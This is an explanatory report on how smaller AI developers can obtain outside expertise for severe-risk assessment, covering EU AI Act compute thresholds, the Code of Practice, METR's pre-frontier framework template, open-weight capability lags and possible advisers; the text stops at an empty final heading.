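# Outside Help with Safety Assessment for Smaller AI Developers

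## Why some AI developers need outside help to assess risk

Before releasing a capable AI model, developers increasingly assess whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by attacking a computer network or building a biological weapon. Several of the largest companies employ specialist teams for this work, but many other organisations do not. Here, a smaller developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies AI models but has few or no staff expert in assessing severe risks. The term refers to expertise more than headcount. The European Union's size classes, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the somewhat larger small mid-caps (SMCs), are based on staff numbers and finances, so an SME may have excellent risk specialists while a much larger firm has none.

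Outside specialists can fill part of the gap. An adviser is a person or team that helps the developer do its own assessment and write its own documents. A specialist pool is a standing group of experts that several developers can call on as needed. Under either arrangement, the developer still decides whether to release the model and is responsible for that decision.

A hypothetical company has 60 staff and a turnover of 20 million euros, and has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its engineers know how to train a model and measure its general ability, but none of them has worked in biosecurity or offensive cybersecurity, or had to say how much risk is too much.

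### The assessment and its documents

In a risk assessment, a developer identifies how a model could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with a limit set beforehand. The invented company might consider a novice who uses its model to break into a hospital's network. Its staff would estimate how much more likely the novice is to succeed with the model than with the tools already available, and how bad the consequences would be. They would then compare those estimates with the level of risk the company had already decided not to accept. The limit needs to be set first because people who choose it after seeing the results can easily choose one that the results satisfy.

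Part of the evidence comes from model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, provides a good example. AISI's testers place a model in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and count how many steps of a 32-step attack it completes on its own. They estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack.

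The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails with poor instructions and a single attempt may succeed with better tools and several attempts, so an inexperienced tester can wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Even AISI, which has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023, acknowledges that its results probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, because its staff did not tune the set-up to them.

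A safety framework describes how a developer assesses risks, what limits it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most define capability thresholds, against which the developer compares its evaluation results. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets one of its thresholds at the ability to enable a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. A model that reaches this threshold would require substantially stronger safeguards.

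Whereas a framework covers all of a developer's models, a model report documents the assessment of one model and the reasons for releasing it. The invented company's report would list the tests its staff ran on the 70-billion-parameter model, how close the results came to each limit, what safeguards are in place and why management considered the remaining risk acceptable. Both documents feature in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 for general-purpose AI models. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must also explain in the model report how they intend the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions. (Whether the law covers a given developer at all depends on thresholds such as the computing power used in training.)

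A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A small developer, for example, might argue that its model cannot give a novice material help with a biological weapon. To support this, it could claim that the model fails at the planning and troubleshooting such a project demands, that testers drew out the model's full ability, and that an outsider could not cheaply train the missing skills into it. Each claim needs its own evidence. If testers did not draw out the model's full ability, its failures in testing are weak evidence that it lacks those skills.

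### Four kinds of smaller developer

Nobody seems to have surveyed which risk-assessment skills different kinds of developer lack, so we have to infer the gaps from the work each kind does. Individual firms won't all fit the pattern.

A small company that trains a large general model, like the invented one, usually has strong machine-learning engineers who can run public benchmarks without help. It tends to lack people who know which steps of a biological or cyber attack are hardest, and so which abilities are worth testing. It often lacks experience of elicitation in those fields too. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, addresses this gap in its policy. According to METR's comparison, the policy covers four threats, including cyberoffence and possibly help with biological weapons, and commits the company to developing detailed evaluations with input from relevant experts before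 it deploys frontier coding models.

A company well behind the leading models may have engineers who filter harmful content. Its managers are likely to reason that others have already released stronger models without disaster. That is sometimes a good argument, but making it properly takes someone who can pick a fair comparison model, check that the comparison holds in each area of risk (an average score can hide one unusually strong ability) and allow for differences in safeguards. The company may have no one who has done this, or who is watching for when the argument stops holding.

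Makers of specialised models can have experts in their field and still need help assessing risk. A firm whose model designs proteins employs biologists, but designing a useful protein takes different skills from working out how someone might misuse the tool. Tests written as questions for a chatbot are of little use for a model whose output is a biological sequence. G42's framework acknowledges that there is less prior research on evaluating and mitigating the risks of biological design tools, so even a well-chosen adviser will have less to draw on.

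The last kind of developer takes someone else's model and trains it further. Its staff know their product and customers, but often know little about the original training data or what the first developer tested. They need to test the model before and after their changes to find out whether they added a dangerous ability or weakened a safeguard. AISI points out that anyone with access to a model's weights (its parameters) can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A firm can also belong to two of these groups, as when a biology company adapts a general model for laboratory work.

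### Advisers, evaluators and auditors

People outside the company can do quite different jobs, and the differences affect how far others can rely on their work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, distinguishes risk evaluation by first parties (the developers themselves), second parties (contractors) and third parties.

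Advisers count as second parties because they work for the developer and their findings become part of the developer's own assessment. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests the model and reaches findings the developer does not control. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI drew on both its own tests and results that Z.ai had reported.

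An auditor, by contrast, is an outside body that checks the developer's practices and claims against a stated standard, and may never run the model. At the invented company, an auditor might ask whether staff ran every test promised in the safety framework, whether they did so before release, and who approved the result.

Evaluators and auditors are third parties in principle, but a contract with the developer can make them less independent. Bommasani and colleagues credit third-party evaluation with three strengths: scale, because thousands of people are willing to take part; diversity of background and discipline; and independence from commercial ties to the developer. A small firm hired to test one model can offer little scale, and its independence depends on the terms of its contract. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want the public to know whether a developer paid the outside testers,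 whether it limited what they could disclose, and how much time and access they had.

One organisation may also take on several roles. METR tests models, publishes an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier, and offers support to companies exploring safety policies. This broad experience is valuable to a newcomer, but an organisation that checks work it helped produce has a conflict of interest.

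### Why trailing developers matter

Severe risk can also come from developers outside the few companies with the most capable models. Most of the evidence for this concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 index points, about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI and Epoch AI have also measured the gap in cyber ability alone.

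| What the testers measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index (Epoch AI, May 2026) | The most capable, on average | 4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| The same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capability index (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

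For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so its July figures suggested that the gap was narrowing. AISI did not claim that the trend would continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen, and it could not tell from its results whether open models would match them. The general figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the general lag is closer to eight months than to four.

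The lag is short by either figure, and AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before today's leading cyber abilities might become available without the same safeguards. A closed model's developer can monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up these options on release. This is already a practical problem. In the summer of 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading US models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

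However, a lag in months does not measure risk. AISI tested only cyber ability and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else, so its figures do not show how far open models trail in other areas, such as biology. Its simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The figures describe the best open-weight models, some of which come from wealthy firms. CAISI notes that Z.ai was worth 7 billion dollars when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The invented company with 60 staff may well be much further behind, and would have to measure for itself how far.

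Whether a model can help a novice build a weapon does not depend on whether a better model exists, so a developer half a year behind the leaders can still have a model that can do this. The main argument for worrying less is that a trailing model adds little risk when people can already get equivalent help elsewhere. This is persuasive if an equally capable model is already free to download with no effective safeguards. It is much weaker if the equivalent model is closed, since its developer can still watch for misuse and cut off the user.

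### Evidence that the expertise is missing

There is little direct evidence of which developers have the necessary skills, and the most visible indicator is which of them have not published a safety framework. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), sixteen organisations promised in May 2024 to publish a framework focused on severe risks. Four more joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from twelve of the twenty. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

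The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, later checked two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), and these two had still not published a framework. The institute did not grade the other four, so their current position is less certain.

A developer that has not published a framework may still have the expertise to assess risk. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to adopting a framework, and may have one that it has not published. In August 2026 it also released a model that classifies AI outputs by safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some safety research and meaningful incident-response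 arrangements. Z.ai later delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese companies also have their own safety commitments, whose language the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the Seoul text.

A published framework doesn't show that a developer has safety staff, either. xAI has published one, yet the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Published frameworks also differ in the parts that require the most specialist skill. By METR's count, all twelve address accountability, but only seven include a commitment to elicit a model's full capability during testing. The five without that commitment are from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the last two have plenty of money.

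Some more direct evidence exists for developers who build on other people's models. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from a public database. They found that developers were generally aware of possible failures but that their practices were often inadequate, especially when preparing a project and choosing which model to build on. That choice matters because developers inherit the model's abilities and weaknesses.

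Gao and colleagues studied direct technical harms, such as leaked data and biased outputs, in general-purpose software. They did not ask whether anyone could assess how useful a model would be to someone making a weapon. Teams that check little for common faults seem unlikely to check more carefully for rare and severe ones, but this is an inference from the study's results. The developers' main difficulty, which recurred throughout development, was that policy and regulation gave them too little guidance on what to do.

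## Working out which assessment and documents are required

A developer can largely work out how much assessment its model needs before it hires anyone, because the rules are now fairly specific. Its staff estimate how much computing went into the model, check which laws apply at that level, and compare the model's abilities with those of other models. The result affects what help to look for. A company whose model comes under the EU's systemic-risk rules needs people who can support a full assessment, whereas one well below the threshold might need only a few days' advice on choosing tests.

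### Estimating training compute

Most of the legal thresholds use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took to train the model. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the 6. The invented company's model has 70 billion parameters, and its engineers trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

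6 × (70 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 1.26 × 10^25 operations

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this model is 26% over that threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model of this size crosses it at about 24 trillion tokens.

Estimates close to the threshold need more care. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those active parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in an annex how to estimate compute from the model's architecture, as above, or from the hardware used. For the hardware estimate, engineers multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the speed the chips actually achieved.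 If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^25, the company should find out why before relying on the lower one.

The total is also cumulative, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A developer whose first estimate is below 10^25 therefore has to keep adding later training to its total. If the invented company had stopped at 15 trillion tokens, it could have added roughly 9 trillion more in later training before crossing the threshold.

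### Duties on either side of the EU threshold

A model can count as general-purpose at well below 10^25 operations. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Both versions of the invented company's model qualify, so the company must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do not include assessing severe risks.

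Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly, so a licence that bans commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the invented company could not avoid the heavier duties by releasing its 30-trillion-token model as open source.

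Those heavier duties include evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. Companies with low turnover or few staff are not exempt. Companies based outside the EU are not exempt either, because the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a convenient place to check the Act's current wording, with this year's amendments marked.

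The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures (1.3 × 10^25 for the invented company) and explains the estimate.

A company well behind the leaders can use the same notification to contest the classification by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The invented company might have a good case, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level and considers both how far a model exceeds the compute threshold and how it scores on benchmarks. However, the company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, since the Commission treats these as a way of managing systemic risk,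 not as proof that the risk is absent. If the argument succeeds, the company must notify again when the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

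### When a company modifies someone else's model

A company that trains an existing model further usually does not take on the original developer's duties. The Commission considers the company the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

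For the invented company's model, a third is 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or another 10 trillion tokens of training. Few customers would come close to that. A customer that reached it would be modifying a model with systemic risk, so the modified model would also be classified as having systemic risk, and the customer would have to notify the Commission and carry out all the systemic-risk duties. If the original were an ordinary general-purpose model, the customer would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

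A modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the lower threshold corresponds to only about 80 billion tokens, an amount some companies use when adapting a model to a new language or profession. The modifier should ask the original developer for the compute figure, as the answer could raise its threshold many times over.

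The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test. The test is also a poor measure of danger, since a company can remove a model's safeguards using far less compute than the threshold and still have no legal duty to assess systemic risk.

### State laws in the United States

The American state thresholds are higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds 500 million dollars have the fullest duties, which include publishing a safety framework. A smaller company over the compute threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it releases such a model.

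New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach, has the same compute and revenue thresholds, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The invented company is far below both thresholds. Its model used about an eighth of the 10^26 operations that the compute threshold requires, and a model of that size would need nearly 240 trillion training tokens to reach it. A company needs to check the definitions, thresholds and dates in Illinois's SB 315 separately, since they may not match California's.

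EU law is the main source of obligations for a developer of this size. A company that sells only in the United States may have no legal duty to assess severe risks, even though selling the same model in the EU would create one.

### What the EU reliefs for small companies change

To count as an SME in the EU, a company needs fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than 50 million euros or a balance sheet of no more than 43 million. The invented company, with 60 staff and 20 million euros, easily qualifies. Linked companies' figures also count, so a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify. SMCs, the next class up, have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to 150 million euros, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

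ACT, an association that represents small technology companies, had objected that several of the AI Act's reliefs stopped at the SME limit. It argued that a successful start-up may outgrow the definition long before it is equipped to comply as a large company. Legislators largely accepted this in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. They acknowledged that SMCs face similar administrative burdens to SMEs and extended several SME measures to SMCs. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the official text.

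ACT lists simpler technical documentation, quality-management systems scaled to company size, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. These mainly help companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for medical devices. They do little for a developer that has to address the systemic risk of a general-purpose model. The invented company gains nothing new from them because it was already an SME.

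The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a recital that allows small companies simpler ways of complying where proportionate, possibly including exemptions from some reporting. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap companies (SMCs) can put less detail in the model report and use lighter governance arrangements. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with giving outside evaluators access and arranging independent tests. They still have to carry out the assessment, and the reliefs do not supply the expertise that a smaller developer lacks.

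There seems to be no published count of real companies that are small enough for these reliefs and also above 10^25. The number is probably low today because training is so expensive. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs 2 euros an hour to rent, the invented company's training run takes almost 9 million chip-hours and costs about 17.5 million euros, close to its entire annual turnover. That excludes salaries and failed experiments. But the SME test requires either turnover or the balance sheet to be low, not both, so a start-up with rich investors and few sales can pass it. The number could grow as computing gets cheaper.

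### Comparing the model with one already judged safe

Signatories of the Code can reduce their work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They apply the test to each risk separately, so a model might pass on manipulation but fail on cyberattacks. The invented company would take these steps.

1. Choose a reference model. It must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result, with its model report already at the AI Office. There must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.
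2. Confirm that enough is known about the reference model, including its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. Identify the new model's risks and check that they include no materially different way of causing the harm.
4. Run up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk. The new model's scores must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
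5. Look for any other difference that could make the new model more dangerous, such as access to new tools or weaker safeguards.
6. Allow a margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in the model report.

A large developer can often use its own previous model, which it knows thoroughly, as the reference model. The invented company has no previous model and knows too little about the leading closed models. Even an open-weight model may come without enough information about its training. The Code assumes sufficient knowledge only when the signatory built the reference model or has everything it would need to assess that model, including the parameters. An adviser who has worked with several open-weight models could save the company a lot of time, or tell it early that no suitable reference model exists.

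If the comparison succeeds for a risk, the developer does not need an independent outside evaluation of that risk, and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If it succeeds for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to update the model report every six months or publish a summary of it. The developer still has to adopt a framework, assess the model and send the report to the AI Office.

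The exemption can also end if the reference model no longer counts as safe. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do all the work it had skipped. New evidence about someone else's model could therefore leave a small company needing evaluators at short notice.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

The Code's chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer below that threshold, like the invented company with its 15-trillion-token version, could instead start from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks to fill in. The policy starts with tests that need few resources and moves to more demanding ones only if earlier results justify them.

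Under the template, a developer treats its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions. The model must score below a general capability threshold on every chosen benchmark. It must also score below every pre-hazard threshold on cheap tests of abilities related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Finally, the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. METR suggests example benchmarks but leaves the thresholds blank, giving the scores of known models and human experts as a guide.

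| Benchmark | What it tests | Reference scores in METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | o1: 91.8%; GPT-4o: 85.7% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | GPT-4o: 76.6%; Grok 2: 76.1% |
| ProtocolQA | Questions about laboratory protocols | Human expert: 79%; o1-preview: 73.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | Understanding of laboratory protocols | Average expert: 38.4%; o1: 33% |
| eyeballvul | Finding vulnerabilities in software | Claude 3 Opus: 14.1% (F1 score) |

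While the model remains below the thresholds, the developer repeats these tests during development and before deployment. It also forecasts how much more compute would take a future model over a limit, and discusses the results with an outside auditor every three to six months.

If any of the three conditions fails, the developer moves to a full evaluation of hazardous abilities. Its staff look for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do and try hard to get the model to complete them, including by training it further and giving it tools. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. Once a condition has failed, the developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods, so a more efficient run can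 reach the fourfold threshold with less than four times the raw operations.

### Replacing the old reference scores

METR describes the general threshold as conservatively below the early-2024 state of the art. Several of the reference scores come from o1, which OpenAI released later that year, but all are now old. A model can be more than a year behind today's best models and still outperform GPT-4o. If the invented company's model scored 88% on MMLU and 80% on MATH, it would exceed any general threshold set below GPT-4o's results, and the company would have to begin full evaluations.

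Raising the limit to match newer models can be a reasonable fix for the general threshold, because it is meant to show whether a developer is well behind the frontier. That reasoning doesn't apply to the pre-hazard thresholds, which indicate how close a model is to being useful for serious harm, whatever other companies have released. On BioLP-Bench, o1 already scored close to the average expert. A company that raised its biological limit to a 2026 model's score could exempt itself from evaluation just when it needed one.

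To replace the general scores, the company has to choose benchmarks on which current models still differ, because a test that nearly every model passes can't show how far behind a model is. It then needs published results for suitable reference models and has to run its own tests in the same way. Among METR's references, for example, the o1-preview score on ProtocolQA combines 32 attempts, while the o1 score on BioLP-Bench comes from one. Both scores are for versions with safeguards, which may have scored lower because they refused some questions.

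For the pre-hazard tests, the company would do better to look for harder tasks with a human-expert baseline and set limits well below that baseline. Someone with experience in the field should judge whether the tasks are closely related to real misuse. A short contract with an adviser suits this work, since choosing the tests needs specialist judgement but the engineers can run most of them. The company should set the new limits before it sees its own model's scores and record why it changed them. Under the template, a committee approves any change at least two weeks before adoption, and the developer publishes the new version with a log of changes.

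### Mistakes to avoid

Developers can easily make the mistake of considering only compute, which the Commission itself calls an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A model that designs proteins may fall outside the general-purpose rules, however much compute it used, because it does not generate language. Yet under METR's template, special training on biological data is enough to end the presumption of safety, even for a small model. The invented company should therefore ask what its training data could have taught the model, as well as how much data there was.

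A relative threshold can mislead in another way. Under the Code, a model is exempt from the security measures against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense at the time of the comparison, because a thief could download the better model instead. But the best open-weight models keep improving, so a developer that stays six months behind them could qualify every year while its own models became far more dangerous in absolute terms. Each comparison with other models therefore needs a fixed limit as well.

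Developers who wait for a finished model before thinking about documents can miss deadlines. The Commission expects them to estimate compute before the large pre-training run, and the Code's deadline for the framework is counted from the notification that follows.

| Task | Latest time |
|---|---|
| Estimate total training compute | Before the large pre-training run |
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
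| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if it may no longer be adequate |

A signatory that uses all the time allowed would need a finished framework six weeks after its first estimate, possibly months before it had a model to test. "Confirmed" means the people responsible have approved the framework, so a company whose board meets quarterly could miss the deadline even with a complete draft. The AI Office may accept a model report up to 15 business days late if the developer acts in good faith and provides an interim version, but the Code offers no similar extension for the framework. The invented company has already trained its model,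 so if it has not notified the Commission, it is late and should do so now without waiting to find an adviser.

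## Finding advisers and agreeing the terms of their work

A developer looking for outside help will find plenty of free advice on the law and much less on severe risks. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, observes that few people know much about the most advanced AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks. Most people with that knowledge work for non-profits, governments or specialist testing firms.

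| Source of help | Who pays | What the developer gets | Covers severe risks? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist non-profits | Donors, governments, sometimes the developer | Advice on policies, threats and tests | Yes | Small teams with many other commitments |
| Government help desks | Taxpayers | Answers about the law | Rarely | They do not test models |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Taxpayers, for SMEs | Supervised testing of AI products | Rarely | Designed for products, not general models |
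| National AI institutes | Taxpayers | Expert testing | Yes | Their announced agreements are with large companies |
| Commercial testers | The developer | Test results and engineering | Depends on the firm | Possible ties to competitors |
| Law firms and general consultancies | The developer | Legal advice and procedures | Usually not | They cannot judge whether a test is hard enough |

### Specialist non-profits

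METR's offer of help is the easiest to find. On its page listing companies' safety policies, METR offers to support "frontier AI labs exploring frontier AI safety policies" and gives an email address. The offer appears to be current, since the list includes policies from as late as May 2026. The wording seems to exclude developers behind the frontier, but METR also wrote a template for them, so a smaller developer could reasonably ask. METR probably wouldn't charge, since it does not accept funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations.

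The company should not expect METR to test its model as well. METR's recent evaluations have been of leading systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also specialises in what AI can do autonomously, so a developer worried about biological weapons needs a different evaluator.

SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris that Campos founded, may be a better match. He says it advises governments, AI safety institutes and companies, and it helped G42 write its framework. It is a young organisation, though. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, one funder noted that many of its staff were junior and that the more experienced ones came mostly from neighbouring fields, such as aviation standards. The funder thought SaferAI had all the necessary skills across its team but might struggle to combine them. That assessment is more than a year old, and SaferAI has since won government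 contracts in Britain and the EU.

Other non-profits specialise in particular risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project for the EU's AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI tests models by attacking their safeguards, and its partner SecureBio assesses biological threats. SecureBio (2026) also develops evaluations for CAISI. Neither organisation's announcement mentions work for small developers, so the invented company would have to ask whether either has time for such work.

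### Public bodies

The European Commission opened its AI Act Service Desk in October 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), a company can submit questions through an online form to a team that works closely with the AI Office. It can also use a compliance checker to see which duties apply. The service is useful for questions such as what to include in a compute estimate. The Commission has already published one answer that could affect the invented company. A developer that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must also count the compute used to generate that data.

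Reed Smith's *Get your AI Act together* says the desk answers technical queries as well as legal ones, but explaining what the Act requires is very different from judging whether a biology test is hard enough. Another law firm, RPC, warned soon after the launch that nobody yet knew how reliable or quick the replies would be (*EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*), so a company with a deadline should send its questions early.

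Some national authorities run similar services. Germany's Federal Network Agency has an online portal for SMEs with a self-assessment tool, explanations of the rules and a way to contact the authority, according to HÄRTING's *The Service Desk of the Federal Network Agency*. The portal, too, helps with legal classification. Developers in other countries, such as Korea or Singapore, should check whether a scheme for small firms includes anyone who can assess severe risks.

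SMEs can use the EU's regulatory sandboxes for free, but these are of little use for a general-purpose model. The Commission has proposed an EU-level sandbox that would open in 2028, which is too late for the invented company.

National AI institutes have the right expertise but are hard for a small firm to reach. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements announced that month were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is the American industry's main government contact for testing, so a small American developer can reasonably approach it but should have another plan.

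### Commercial testers and consultancies

Public contracts are a good way to find firms that can test models. When AISI wanted a partner to evaluate cyber and autonomous capabilities in July 2025, it received 18 bids, according to Find a Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. A British contract that SaferAI won that October had only one bid, according to Find a Tender, and the buyer awarded it without competition for technical reasons. Two contracts are limited evidence, but they suggest that a developer may have a choice of cyber testers and very little choice for more unusual work.

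Developers could also approach the FAR.AI consortium's subcontractors, such as Equistamp, which builds evaluations, and Nemesys Insights, which specialises in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A developer that already has a biosecurity adviser might need only evaluation engineers.

Law firms and general risk consultancies can set up approval procedures, check deadlines and draft contracts. But they can produce a professional-looking safety framework without knowing whether its limits make sense. If the invented company hires one, it should ask who will choose the tests and what evaluations that person has worked on.

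### What came of the Scale AI agreement

In February 2025 the US government appeared to be opening its testing to smaller developers. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data, agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Scale became the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Until then, the institute had tested models only from large companies.

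Scale AI promised that model builders of all sizes would be able to use the new tests. They could test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world. Scale said it would give interested companies more details in the coming weeks.

The agreement had limited relevance to severe risk. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, and tests of these would measure how capable a developer's model was, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Scale did have some relevant experience from its evaluation lab's work on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity and cybersecurity.

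In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and took a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025). Other clients worried that Meta might learn about their AI development. OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too (Fortune, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). Scale's interim chief executive denied that Meta had preferential access to anything (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

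Scale still works with governments, but its offer to small developers seems to have faded. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) describes the evaluation lab's expansion into a larger research group. *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (Scale AI, 2026) presents the agreement as joint work on evaluation methods, with Scale running the tests and the government interpreting the results. Neither mentions testing for small developers.

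There seem to be no published results from the joint programme and no public record of a small developer using it, though some may have used it privately, since they did not have to share their results. The invented company could still ask Scale for a quote as an ordinary customer, but it shouldn't plan its assessment around the 2025 promise.

### Choosing an adviser

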